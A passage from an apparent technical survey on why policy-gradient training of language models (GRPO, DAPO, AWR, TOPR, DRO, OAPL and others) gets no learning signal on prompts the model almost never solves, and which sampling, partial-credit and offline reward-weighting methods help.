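Bay and Yearick calculated the Big-Math column from published records of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem in 64 attempts, not from a training run. The model never solved 4.0 per cent of the problems and always solved 7.2 per cent. Bay and Yearick conclude that no group size can produce a signal on these problems. That is too strong for the unsolved ones, because a model can fail all 64 attempts and still be able to produce the right answer. At the test prompt's success rate, it would fail all 64 attempts 94 per cent of the time.

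Rates are even higher in training logs. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed a GRPO run with groups of eight on MATH, a set of competition problems. Rewards within the group were identical in 58.8 per cent of 16,882 logged steps, and the share rose from 53.6 per cent early in training to 61.8 per cent late. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained models to call external tools and found that rewards varied for only around 20 per cent of prompts. The share was this low on one of the two datasets even though prompts that were too easy or too hard had been removed before training.

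These figures include both groups whose answers are all correct and groups whose answers are all wrong. As a model improves, it solves more prompts on every attempt, so a rising share of same-reward groups can be a sign of success. Only the all-wrong groups correspond to the test prompt.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested GRPO on MATH problems that almost never give a mixed group. It sampled 512 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and trained on 190 problems for which all 512 were right or all 512 were wrong. The advantages vanished, leaving only the KL penalty to drive the updates, and that penalty cannot teach a right answer. The result confirms the derivation in a language model, but it does not show that the model could not solve the failed problems. A problem with the test prompt's success rate would still produce 512 failures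 in a row 60 per cent of the time.

### Dropping unanimous groups

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which draws more prompts than the batch needs, discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, and fills the batch with groups that contain both. This makes better use of each update, but generating the discarded answers still takes compute, and the model learns nothing from prompts whose answers are all wrong. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) object in *ExTra* that such filtering throws away the hard problems from which a model could learn most.

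The trainer could instead keep redrawing answers to the same prompt until it gets a mixed group. On the test prompt, this would take about 1,000 answers on average, but the update would teach C. Bay and Yearick simulated redrawing with 6,000 prompts, each with its own single parameter and a starting difficulty taken from Big-Math. After 150 steps, GRPO had raised the mean solve rate on the initially hardest quarter of prompts to 0.99 and Dr. GRPO to 0.88. The version with redrawing learned fastest but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Because the prompts shared no parameters, the simulation is weak evidence of how a language model would divide its learning between easy and hard prompts.

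Other methods try to avoid sampling same-reward groups at all. Liu, Qian and colleagues observed that once a model answers a tool-calling prompt correctly every time, it usually does so again in the next pass, with a probability above 0.8 on single requests and above 0.9 on longer conversations. They therefore skip such prompts for one or two passes. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores and reuses prompts that recently gave a strong signal. It produced far fewer same-reward groups and raised accuracy faster at first, but the baseline eventually caught up. Both methods save compute, but neither helps the model learn from prompts on which all its answers are wrong.

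### Larger and adaptive groups

Sampling more answers can let the model learn from a prompt it failed, provided it has some chance of solving it. The number needed rises steeply with difficulty. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 answers at a success rate of one half, and 69 at 5 per cent, for its average update to reach 95 per cent of what an infinitely large group would give. Their approximate formula gives about 2,500 for the test prompt, but it underestimates at such low success rates. Just to have a 50 per cent chance of seeing C at least once takes 693 answers.

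*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) describes an adaptive trainer that starts with a few answers per prompt, keeps the prompts whose rewards vary most, and samples more answers for those over several rounds. With Qwen2.5-3B, it reached the target accuracy on mathematics with up to 2.3 times fewer answers than the baselines. With Qwen3-8B on coding problems, it matched GRPO's final result with 1.49 times fewer. These savings matter because generating answers took at least half the training time in the paper's measurements. But the method moves samples away from failed prompts and towards those that the model already solves sometimes. It would drop the test prompt after the first round in nearly every case, because the first few answers would all be wrong.

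*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) instead adjusts the sampling temperature for each prompt according to the prompt's history. A higher temperature can restore the training signal from a prompt that the model always solves, because it produces some wrong answers to compare with the right ones. On a prompt that the model always fails, a higher temperature helps only if it produces a right answer, and higher temperatures did not help PPO in Razin and colleagues' 2023 experiments.

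### Advantages without a difference in reward

If the rewards in a group are equal, the trainer can compute an advantage from another signal. RL-ZVP (Le et al.) uses the policy's entropy at each token, which is high where the model could have continued in several ways. This makes the update nonzero, but entropy does not indicate which continuation is right.

On the test prompt, if each answer is a single token, the policy has the same entropy before writing A as before writing B, so an all-wrong group gives both the same advantage. Scores average to zero over all answers, so their average over the wrong answers alone is almost zero. This average has length 0.0012, as small as the original policy gradient. With a negative advantage, the update favours C on average, but only by this small amount, and in any single group the random variation in how many times A and B are sampled has a much larger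 effect. A related method, LENS, penalizes wrong answers more when the model is more confident in them. On the test prompt, this would move probability mostly from A to B.

In a long answer, a change at a point where the model is uncertain may still lead it to try a different approach, so entropy could help with exploration. The experiments don't clearly show whether it does, because they report average benchmark scores and don't track the failed prompts. In a comparison that trained only on unanimous groups, the method in *Beyond Entropy* (2026) beat RL-ZVP by 3.2 per cent on average. It replaces entropy with a contrastive measure meant to indicate how likely each token is to be correct. A better guide to correctness therefore helped, though some of the unanimous groups presumably contained only correct answers.

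Another option is to rank tied answers by a proxy reward. When all the answers in a group have the same reward, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* instead rewards each answer by how strongly it activates internal features of the model that it associates with reasoning. Together with a second change that reweighted individual tokens, this raised the average over five benchmarks from 36.7 to 38.4 per cent, but that average does not separate the effects of the two changes. If all the answers are wrong, the proxy can only favour the wrong answer that activates those features most strongly.

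### Partial credit

Denser rewards give more credit to wrong answers that got further through the problem. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used another model to break each problem into sub-questions with checkable answers before training began. During training, the model being trained first attempts the original problem eight times. If fewer than half the attempts succeed, it tries again with the sub-questions, but not their answers, in the prompt. It earns credit for a sub-question only if it also answered all the earlier ones correctly. Eight attempts that all miss the final answer can then earn different rewards.

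With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks was 55.8 per cent after ordinary GRPO and 65.9 per cent with partial credit. Applying the sub-questions to every problem gave only 58.5 per cent, so restricting them to hard problems mattered. With this remedy, the model can learn from a prompt even when every attempt fails, but someone has to supply the intermediate steps and their answers. Some attempts must also get further than others, because if all eight fail at the first sub-question, they still receive the same reward.

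Partial credit is less dependable when the trainer estimates it from the model's own attempts. An October 2025 experiment tested two such methods on a task where the model initially had no success.

### Training that starts with zero reward

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a path-finding task. The model receives the connections of a star-shaped graph, with several branches leading out from a central node, and must find the path from the centre to the end of one branch. This requires exploring branches and backtracking. In the hard version, with ten branches of length ten, the model never sampled a correct path. They chose not to use SFT as a first phase.

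Four methods failed to solve the hard version:

- Dr. GRPO received no reward and so had nothing to learn from.
- VinePPO rates each reasoning step by sampling completions from before and after it and comparing their success rates. All the completions failed, so every step got the same rating.
- Progress Rewards does the same with completions from a separate model, the prover. With the standard prover, these failed as well.
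- Best-of-N-aware finetuning trains the model to get at least one of N answers right. It puts large negative weights on wrong answers when failure is likely, and with a weak KL penalty the model began to repeat the same characters. A stronger penalty stabilized training, but the success rate stayed at zero.

All four methods succeeded on an easier version with three branches of length three, which the model initially solved about 20 per cent of the time. A faulty implementation is therefore unlikely to have caused the failures.

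Prakash and Buvanesh also tried Progress Rewards with provers that could already solve about 65 and 85 per cent of the hard graphs. The ratings were then nonzero on about half or more of the steps, but the model still failed and often produced repetitive text. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained. A nonzero signal is therefore not enough, since it also has to favour steps that the model can take.

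Changing the training data worked. When half the training graphs had five branches of length five, Dr. GRPO learned to solve these and then began to solve the hard ones. Much easier graphs did not help. The model learned to explore both branches and then guess when there were only two, and to look up the answer directly when the branches had length two. In both cases it solved the easy half of the data, and the training reward levelled off near 0.5. Mixing all the difficulties also worked, so a developer does not need to know in advance which difficulty is right.

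The first signal for the hard prompts could come from other prompts. One of the provers trained only on graphs with five branches, yet it solved about 65 per cent of the hard prompts. The test prompt cannot reproduce this remedy because it shares no parameters with other prompts. The experiment used one synthetic task and one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the finding extends to mathematics or code.

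### Easier versions of the same problem

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* offers some evidence from mathematics. The experimenters took problems that the model had failed eight times, replaced a number in the question with an unknown, supplied the original answer, and asked for the missing number. Training on these rewritten problems gave higher accuracy on all five benchmarks than training on the originals. Accuracy rose from 15.8 to 26.5 per cent on Minervamath and from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent on AIME 2024, though the latter is a rise from one problem to four out of 30. The rewritten set was also larger, with up to two new prompts for each number in a problem, so some of the gain may come from quantity. The benchmarks also don't show whether the model learned to solve the original problems.

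### Hints and demonstrations

A trainer can also start the model partway through a solution. Hu and colleagues have the model continue from the beginning of one of its own failed answers. The success rate from scratch is the average of the success rates after all possible beginnings, so at least one beginning must be at least as good as starting from scratch. They look for such a beginning by choosing the one with the lowest average entropy. Across 600 beginnings from hard problems, average entropy correlated weakly with success (−0.23).

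With Qwen3-1.7B, this step alone raised accuracy on a single attempt by 0.9 points over GRPO but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 1.2 points. Adding a bonus for correct answers that differed from earlier ones raised both measures above GRPO, by 4.9 and 6.8 points. Training updates the model only on the new part of the answer, so the model learns how to continue from a good beginning but not how to write one. If the model has no chance of solving a problem from scratch, it also has none after any beginning it could write itself.

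Demonstrations remove this dependence on the model's own answers. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on a teacher's solutions to the hardest questions. A trainer could also add a teacher's answer to the group. On the test prompt, a group of seven wrong answers and a C supplied by the teacher has mixed rewards, and GRPO takes the same step of length 0.41 as if the model had written C itself.

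However, ReLIFT did not clearly beat RL-ZVP, which uses no teacher, in a comparison in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). With Qwen3.5-0.8B, ReLIFT scored 28.1 on text tasks and 46.9 on tasks with images, while RL-ZVP scored 29.0 and 45.8. These scores are again averages over benchmarks, and prompts that the model never solves may have little effect on them.

A supplied answer produces a large step only because the trainer treats it as if the model had sampled it. The model writes C once in 1,000 answers, but the trainer has made it one of the eight in the group. The usual correction for answers from another source would multiply C's contribution by the ratio of these rates, 1/1,000 to 1/8, or about 0.008, which would make the average gradient as small as before.

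## Training on fixed data weighted by reward

A developer collects prompts, answers and rewards once. The trainer then raises the likelihood of each answer in proportion to a weight computed from its reward. The model generates no new answers during training, and the code is the same as for supervised finetuning (SFT) except that each answer's loss is multiplied by its weight. Methods of this kind differ in whether they make smaller updates on answers that the model would rarely have written itself.

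### From the optimal policy to weighted likelihood

The KL-regularized objective has the optimum π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. A trainer can move the model towards this distribution by minimizing

KL(π_opt ‖ π) = Σ_y π_opt(y) log π_opt(y) − Σ_y π_opt(y) log π(y).

The first sum doesn't depend on the model. Substituting the formula for π_opt into the second leaves a quantity to maximize:

(1/Z) E[exp(r(y)/β) log π(y)], with y drawn from π_ref.

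This is SFT on the reference policy's answers, each weighted by exp(r/β). The average is over a fixed distribution, so the answers only need to be collected once. Policy gradient minimizes the same divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(π ‖ π_opt). That average is over the current policy, so it needs new answers as the policy changes. If the model can represent π_opt exactly, both divergences are minimized at π_opt.

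Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive advantage-weighted regression (AWR) this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. AWR subtracts the policy's mean reward V from the reward before exponentiating, whereas reward-weighted regression exponentiates the reward itself. The subtraction multiplies all the weights for a prompt by the same number, so it leaves the target for that prompt unchanged but changes the prompt's influence on the batch. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, each answer to a prompt that the model always solves gets a weight of about 22,000 under reward weighting and 1 under advantage weighting.

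AWR also treats Z as 1 and replaces the frozen reference with the policy from the previous round of sampling, so the target moves each round. On the test prompt with β = 1 and exact averages, each round multiplies the odds of C by 2.7. After seven rounds the probability of C is above one half, while the optimum for a penalty anchored to the starting model is 0.27 per cent. Zhu and colleagues blame this moving target for the instability they saw when they ran AWR on resampled answers.

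Stored answers can come from any distribution q, not only the reference policy. If each answer y has weight w(y), the weighted likelihood is highest when the model's distribution is q(y) w(y), rescaled to sum to one. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, use this result to explain why weighted likelihood needs no correction for the source of its data, because the reward then reweights q instead of the reference policy. An answer that q never gives has probability zero at the optimum, whatever its reward.

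### The first gradient is a covariance

The gradient of the weighted likelihood is E[w(y) s(y)], where y comes from q and s is the score under the model in training. If the stored answers come from the starting policy, the scores average to zero at the first step, and the gradient is

E[w s] = Cov(w, s), with ‖Cov(w, s)‖ ≤ SD(w) · √E‖s‖².

The bound for policy gradient had the standard deviation of the reward in the same place. The first gradient is therefore small whenever the weights hardly vary over the model's likely answers. If all the answers receive the same reward, the weights are equal for every β and the gradient is zero. If the rewards differ by a small amount Δ, a small β can still give the answers very different weights, because the ratio of their weights is exp(Δ/β).

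On the test prompt, A and B have the same weight, so every gradient in the table points along the score of C. The table gives each gradient's length as a multiple of 1.23, the length of the supervised gradient towards C. The exponential weights are divided by their mean, and the filtered method averages over the answers it keeps. In the last column, the trainer computes these means within groups of eight answers.

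| Weight | Probability of C at the optimum | First gradient, exact average | First gradient, average over groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 100% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| exp(r/β), β = 1 | 0.27% | 0.0017 | 0.0012 |
| exp(r/β), β = 0.1 | 96% | 0.96 | 0.007 |
| Correct answers only | 100% | 1 | 0.008 |

Weighting by raw rewards gives exactly the policy gradient. Exponential weights with β = 1 give a gradient about 1.7 times as large, which is still tiny. With β = 0.1, the exact gradient is almost as large as in SFT on C, so by this measure the method no longer has the policy gradient's weakness.

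The last column shows why the obstacle remains in practice. At β = 0.1, almost the entire gradient comes from C, which has 22,000 times the weight of A or B but makes up only one answer in a thousand. The small β therefore removes the obstacle from the expected gradient, but a sample of eight contains C only 0.8 per cent of the time.

The sampling problem is worse with a fixed dataset than with on-policy training. An on-policy trainer eventually samples C, but if the developer stores eight answers once, C is almost certainly missing and is never added. Training also pushes the probability of C toward zero, because the model learns to imitate the stored As and Bs, which all have the same positive weight, and their likelihood is highest when C has probability zero.

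A small β also magnifies errors in the reward. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives A a reward of 0.1. With β = 1, this raises A's weight by 11 per cent. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the weight by 2.7, and in a dataset without C the model's target probability for A rises from 60 to 80 per cent. The trainer cannot tell such an error from a real difference between two answers. Sakhi and colleagues warn that even with a perfect reward, sharp exponential weights concentrate the model on the few highest-weighted answers in a small sample, so its output loses variety.

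### Weighted training on fresh samples

Exponential weights can reach extreme values, so implementations usually cap them. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the exponential advantage weight by a second factor that discounts answers that have become more likely than under the reference policy, then caps the product. Its derivation uses two KL penalties, one towards the policy that wrote the current samples and one towards the frozen reference, the original anchor that AWR drops. A cap weakens the gradient on hard prompts. If it limited every weight on the test prompt to 20, an arbitrary figure, the undivided weights would give a gradient only 0.019 times the supervised one.

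He and colleagues ran their method, DAR, on fresh samples, so the comparison below tests the loss, not the use of stored data. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answering as a helpful or a harmless assistant. GPT-4-Turbo judged each method's best checkpoint. The numbers are percentage win rates against a reference, averaged over three seeds.

| Method, on fresh samples | TL;DR | Helpful | Harmless |
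|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65.9 | 72.9 | 82.2 |
| RLOO | 80.2 | 88.3 | 84.6 |
| DPO | 78.5 | 89.8 | 83.6 |
| SFT on the best of several answers | 98.1 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| DAR | 98.3 | 92.7 | 85.8 |

The large gap on TL;DR may partly reflect a judge's preference for summaries that contain more. DAR's summaries averaged 250 characters and those from best-answer SFT averaged 409, compared with 162 for RLOO. On the other two tasks, the gap between DAR and the next method is 3 points or less. The comparison with DPO is also uneven, because DPO received only pairwise preferences from the AI annotator while the other methods received numerical rewards. The table is reasonable evidence that weighted likelihood can match policy gradient when both have fresh answers. However, these tasks rarely resemble the test prompt, because learned rewards for summaries and conversations seldom tie.

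### Keeping only the good answers

Filtering gives each example a weight of zero or one. RAFT filters by rejection sampling, while STaR, a method for mathematics, keeps solutions that reach the correct answer. ReST also filters the model's own answers, then uses SFT on those that remain. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) note in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that such methods differ mainly in which data they include.

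Let p be the model's probability of success on a prompt. If the trainer keeps only correct answers and averages their scores, the exact result at the first step is

E[s(y) | y correct] = ∇p / p = ∇ log p.

Policy gradient follows ∇p. Dividing by p removes the factor that made it small, and on the test prompt ∇ log p is the full supervised gradient towards C. But a group of G answers contributes nothing when none of them is correct, so its average update is

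[1 − (1 − p)^G] ∇ log p.

With G = 1 this is ∇p, the policy gradient. As G grows, it approaches ∇ log p. With G = 8 on the test prompt, the factor in brackets is 0.008, so on average filtering learns about eight times faster than policy gradient and about 125 times more slowly than SFT on a supplied C. Its learning speed increases in proportion to G until G reaches roughly 1/p.

For a fixed number of sampled answers, *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) defines a continuous family of objectives that runs from expected reward to maximum likelihood and beyond. In this analysis, moving closer to maximum likelihood isn't always better. The best objective also depends on how noisy the estimate is and which metric the developer uses to judge the model.

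When every answer is wrong, a threshold discards them all, but a trainer that always keeps the top-ranked answer must choose among tied ones and imitate an arbitrary A or B. If the choice is random, these updates cancel on average at the first step, but they still add noise.

Quark puts a token for the reward level in front of each stored answer and trains with SFT on all of them, including the bad ones. When the model is in use, it is given the token for the highest level. A perfectly trained model would then give each answer in proportion to its frequency among the stored answers with that label, which is the same target as filtering. On the test prompt, only one stored answer in a thousand has the label for success, so its share of the gradient is as small as the policy gradient unless the trainer samples the labels evenly. If C is missing from the stored answers, the success label never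 appears with this prompt in training, and the model would have to generalize from successful answers to other prompts. Hu and colleagues' 2023 study of offline learning from human feedback, one of the alternatives that Razin and colleagues listed, brought together filtering, reward weighting and conditioning as ways to train on stored answers without PPO.

### Raw rewards as weights

The simplest weight is the reward itself. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, justify it with the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. Applied to the ratio u = π(y)/q(y), it gives, for rewards that are never negative,

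E_π[r] = E_q[r · π/q] ≥ E_q[r · (1 + log(π/q))].

The right-hand side is the reward-weighted log-likelihood plus a constant. The two sides are equal at π = q, so any policy that has a higher right-hand side than q must also have a higher expected reward. Training on stored answers is therefore guaranteed to improve on q, at least when the averages are exact.

The bound becomes looser as the model moves away from its data. On the test prompt, with answers from the starting policy, the true expected reward and the bound both start at 0.001. Once the model answers C every time, the true expected reward is 1, but the bound is only 0.001 × (1 + ln 1,000), or about 0.008. Mukherjee and colleagues expect the bound to be loose in practice.

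Training on a fixed set is also slower than policy gradient, even though their first gradients match. In policy gradient, C gets more weight as the model writes it more often, whereas its share of a stored dataset stays at one in a thousand. With very small steps and exact averages, raising C's probability to one half takes about 5,300 units of time on stored answers, compared with about 670 for policy gradient. Dividing the weights for each prompt by their mean removes this delay, but with right-or-wrong rewards it turns the method into filtering.

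Adding a constant to every reward changes the target here, although it is harmless in policy gradient and cancels in exponential weights. If the rewards on the test prompt were 9, 9 and 10 instead of 0, 0 and 1, the optimum would be the starting policy with C's probability raised from 0.10 to 0.11 per cent. Nearly all of the training would go toward imitating A and B. Mukherjee and colleagues also use a range of 9 to 10 as an example, but to illustrate needless noise in the gradient. Their remedy is to standardize the rewards by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. This makes some weights negative, so the lower bound no longer holds and they can only bound the size of the error.

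Mukherjee and colleagues tested both versions, ReFit (raw rewards) and SWiFt (standardized rewards), on conversations in which a model asks clarifying questions before it answers. For each question-answering benchmark, they generated 500 conversations, scored each one as a whole, and trained on this fixed set. The baselines were the original model, two variants of SFT on the most rewarding conversations, and two variants of DPO. They report major gains over SFT and DPO in the reward they optimized, and improvements in other qualities such as reasoning and pedagogical value.

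They attribute the gains to information that the baselines discard, since both SFT on selected conversations and DPO reduce the reward to a threshold. That explanation makes sense when a conversation can be partly good. But if rewards only mark answers as right or wrong, a threshold discards no information, and ReFit and SFT on correct answers use the same data.

### Importance ratios and supplied answers

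Suppose a demonstrator has answered C, which earns a reward of 1. Every method so far takes a step at least as large as a supervised step, even if the model has never written C itself. Whether the step stays that large depends on how the trainer handles the mismatch between the demonstrator and the model.

If the trainer weights each answer y by the importance ratio π(y)/q(y) to correct for the mismatch between the policy π and the data distribution q, the average gradient shrinks back to the policy gradient. The same happens with a teacher's answer in a GRPO group.

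GOLD, an earlier offline method by Pang and He, replaces the unknown q with a constant and weights answers by the policy's own probability. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to rewards for whole answers. On the test prompt, the weight for a demonstrated C is 0.001, so the method would almost ignore the one answer that matters. Pang and He intended to emphasize examples to which the model already assigns high probability, which protects against bad data. A lower limit on the token probabilities keeps the weight above zero.

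Baheti and colleagues avoid the problem with an approximation. Their method, advantage-leftover-lunch reinforcement learning (A-LoL), begins with SFT on the dataset and treats the resulting model as if it were the source of the stored answers. The gradient for an answer is

A(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y)] · s(y).

The policy starts as a copy of π_ref, so every ratio is 1 at the first step, and clipping later keeps the ratios near 1. A demonstrated C therefore gets a gradient almost as large as in supervised training, even if the real source produced C far more often than the model does. The advantage A(y) is the reward minus the reference model's expected reward, which a small added network learns to predict. A-LoL discards every answer with a negative advantage. On the test prompt the expected reward is 0.001, so the rewards of A and B fall just below it and only C remains.

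Baheti and colleagues tested A-LoL on four generation tasks. On the Helpful and Harmless Assistant benchmark, they trained 7-billion-parameter models of the same design with several offline methods, using multiple random seeds, and compared them with PPO. A-LoL and its variants earned about the same average reward as DPO, with less variation between runs and more diverse answers, and human judges rated them the most helpful and safe. In some runs, A-LoL nearly reached its best result after only 30 per cent more training steps than the initial SFT. On dialogue tasks, it also handled four or more reward functions at once, whereas a preference dataset would have offered a single ranking.

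This is good evidence that a developer can replace PPO with weighted SFT when the dataset contains answers better than the model's average. The experiments do not test datasets without such answers, where discarding bad answers leaves nothing to train on.

### Using the wrong answers as well

Le Roux and colleagues show why it is dangerous to give negative weights to wrong answers in stored data, even though such answers are plentiful on hard prompts. The log-likelihood of an answer can fall without limit, so an objective that increases as it falls has no maximum. In on-policy training, an answer that has become unlikely stops appearing in the samples, but a stored dataset still contains it, so training keeps lowering its likelihood.

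Penalizing wrong answers can move probability from one wrong answer to another. Suppose the dataset for the test prompt holds five As and three Bs, each with reward −1. The gradient on each answer's logit is the policy's current probability of that answer minus the answer's share of the dataset, which gives −0.025 for A, +0.024 for B and +0.001 for C. The first step therefore moves probability from A to B. B's probability then exceeds its share by more, so the next step is larger, and the model ends up answering B almost every time, even though the data contained only penalties.

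Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), introduced by Le Roux and colleagues, modifies REINFORCE, the plain policy-gradient method that multiplies the reward by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. TOPR gives a correct answer full weight, however unlikely it is under the policy. It multiplies a wrong answer's weight by the importance ratio, capped at 1, so the penalty fades as the answer becomes unlikely. This taper gives the objective an upper limit.

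When the data come from the starting policy, all the ratios are 1 at first, so TOPR's first expected gradient is the policy gradient and vanishes under the same conditions. But a demonstration of C gets a full supervised step under TOPR and only a thousandth of one under ordinary importance weighting.

Le Roux and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on MATH. The starting model generated 16 answers to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems and 32 to each of the 7,500 in MATH. They then trained for a single pass over these answers, with rewards of 1 and −1 and no KL penalty. On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and most of its answers were unusable by the end. PPO made little progress because most answers soon left its clipping range. DPO did better than both but fell well short of TOPR. SFT on the correct answers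 alone was stable but reached substantially lower accuracy than TOPR.

Two further results concern rare answers. Le Roux and colleagues counted the GSM8K test problems that the model solved in few or none of its attempts, and TOPR reduced this number more than training on correct answers did. These were new problems, so the model must have transferred what it learned from others. They also used a training set with 10 per cent correct answers, varied the relative weight of correct and wrong ones, and compared TOPR with a version that also applies the capped ratio to correct answers. When correct answers had little weight, the many penalties lowered the probability of right answers along with wrong ones. The model recovered with TOPR but not with the other version, because the ratio had shrunk the gradient of the correct answers. This is an offline example of the vanishing gradient, and the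 remedy is to leave the ratio off correct answers. With more correct answers, the two versions performed about equally, and the one with ratios on both kinds reached a slightly higher best accuracy.

They varied that weight by subtracting a baseline c from the rewards. Off-policy, a baseline changes the expected gradient as well as its noise, because the average score over stored answers is generally not zero. If half the answers are correct, a baseline of 0.8 gives correct answers a weight of 0.2 and wrong ones a weight of −1.8, which amounts to a dataset with 10 per cent correct answers. Accuracy on both benchmarks peaked when correct answers made up 10 to 20 per cent of the total weight.

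### Regressing log-ratios on reward

The formula for the optimal policy also supports a regression. Taking its logarithm gives, for each answer separately,

β log[π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)] = r(y) − V*, where V* = β log Z.

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, turn this equation into a loss called direct reward optimization (DRO):

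½ E_q[(r(y) − V − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)])²].

A second network, trained jointly with the policy, estimates V for each prompt. Because the equation holds for every answer, the loss can be computed on answers from any source, and one scored answer per prompt is enough. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users fit this format and are easier to collect than pairwise comparisons.

Gradient descent on the DRO loss moves the policy along β times the average of (r − V − β log[π/π_ref]) s. At the start, the log-ratio is zero. If the answers come from the starting policy, V also drops out because the scores average to zero. The direction is then β times the policy gradient, and Richemond and colleagues divide by β in their implementation. DRO's first step therefore shrinks on the same prompts as a policy gradient step.

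π_opt and V* are provably the only solution if the data contain every answer that the reference policy can give. Otherwise, the loss can have other solutions. Suppose the dataset's only answer to the test prompt is a demonstrated C. The loss is zero at the intended solution, but it is also zero if the policy doesn't change and V equals C's reward of 1. If the value network memorized the reward for this prompt, the policy would learn nothing from it. DRO can learn from one answer per prompt only because V must generalize across prompts and so cannot fit each reward exactly.

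Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on scored answers from UltraFeedback. The main baseline was KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which also learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. PaLM 2 judged the best checkpoint of each method. DRO beat KTO in 63.4 per cent of comparisons with the smaller model and 57.5 per cent with the larger one, and beat the starting model in 78.9 and 81.5 per cent respectively. The smaller model's win rate over the starting model fell to 70.5 per cent when β was 0.1 instead of 1. This drop is consistent with a small β magnifying reward errors, though a weaker penalty could also do harm in other ways. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that their study covers few tasks and small models.

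DRO treats the whole answer as one action. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) argues that DRO must therefore add up any rewards for individual reasoning steps, which discards the information about which step earned each reward. The paper's offline method, DQO, treats the answer as a sequence of steps and can apply each reward to the step that earned it. When all the stored answers to a prompt have wrong final results, step rewards could still distinguish them, provided that someone supplies those rewards.

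Researchers also use regression to train on fresh or slightly old samples. Zhu and colleagues replace AWR's exponential weights with a squared error between log-probabilities and keep the original model as the reference model. In tests with language models of up to 7 billion parameters, their method scored higher than PPO for the same number of samples and was less prone to sudden drops in score. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) starts from the squared loss between log-probabilities and develops a family of losses for on-policy and off-policy data.

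### The strongest off-policy result on reasoning

In large training systems, the copy of the model that writes answers often lags behind the copy in training. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, accept this lag instead of correcting for it. Their method, OAPL, uses the squared loss with the lagging copy as both the source of the answers and the reference. It needs no value network, since it estimates V* from a group of G answers:

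V̂ = β log[(1/G) Σ_i exp(r_i/β)].

OAPL is semi-online, with long intervals between updates of the writing copy, and the trainer discards the old answers at each update.

On three mathematics competitions (AIME 25, HMMT 25 and BRUMO 25), OAPL scored higher than GRPO with importance ratios. Ritter and colleagues averaged the best accuracy from each of three runs, which inflates both methods' scores. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, OAPL matched or beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified GRPO, while using about a third as many generated answers. In the coding runs, the copy of the model that generated answers lagged behind the copy being trained by as many as 400 updates. The chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts rose steadily for k from 1 to 256. This rise suggests that OAPL did more than make already common answers more common, though it doesn't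 show which training problems the model began to solve.

Groups in which every answer earns the same reward still provide no reward signal in OAPL. If all eight answers earn 0, V̂ and every advantage are 0, so the loss only pulls the policy back towards the copy that wrote the answers. When rewards differ, the loss trains the model to multiply each answer's probability by exp(r_i/β) divided by the group's average of that quantity. This ratio can't exceed G, the number of answers in the group. If C appears once among eight answers, its target probability can therefore rise from 0.1 to at most 0.8 per cent, however small β is. Raising it further requires sampling again from the updated model, which produces C more often.

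Sakhi and colleagues found that losses of this kind don't generally aim at the exponential optimum from which they are derived. Let ρ be the factor by which the target policy changes an answer's probability. For a fixed advantage A, they show that

log ρ + κρ = A/β,

where the number κ makes the probabilities sum to one. If κ is zero, ρ is exp(A/β), as in the standard formula. If κ is positive, ρ grows much more slowly for answers with a high advantage, so a few lucky samples can't dominate. If it is negative, the target is more aggressive than the exponential one, and training risks collapse. The sign depends on the baseline that the trainer subtracts.

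Estimating V̂ from a small group can produce the aggressive case. This explains why implementations of OAPL and its on-policy predecessor A*-PO use a larger β to compute the advantage than to penalize movement, although their theory does not call for this. Sakhi and colleagues instead subtract the group's mean reward and add β, which guarantees a positive κ. In their experiments, this version was less sensitive than OAPL to the strength of the penalty and more stable with older answers.

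The cautious target is slower to make rare answers common. On the test prompt with β = 0.1 and exact averages, the exponential target gives C a probability of 96 per cent, while the cautious target gives it 0.9 per cent, roughly nine times its starting value. The trainer therefore needs several rounds of fresh answers to make C common, and C still has to appear in the first round.

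## Direct preference optimization and what sets the size of its gradient

Regressing log-ratios on reward requires an estimate of V* for each prompt. DPO avoids this by using only differences between two answers to the same prompt. V* is the same for both answers, so it cancels. DPO also doesn't need numerical rewards, because it is trained only on which of two answers an annotator preferred.

### From comparisons to a loss

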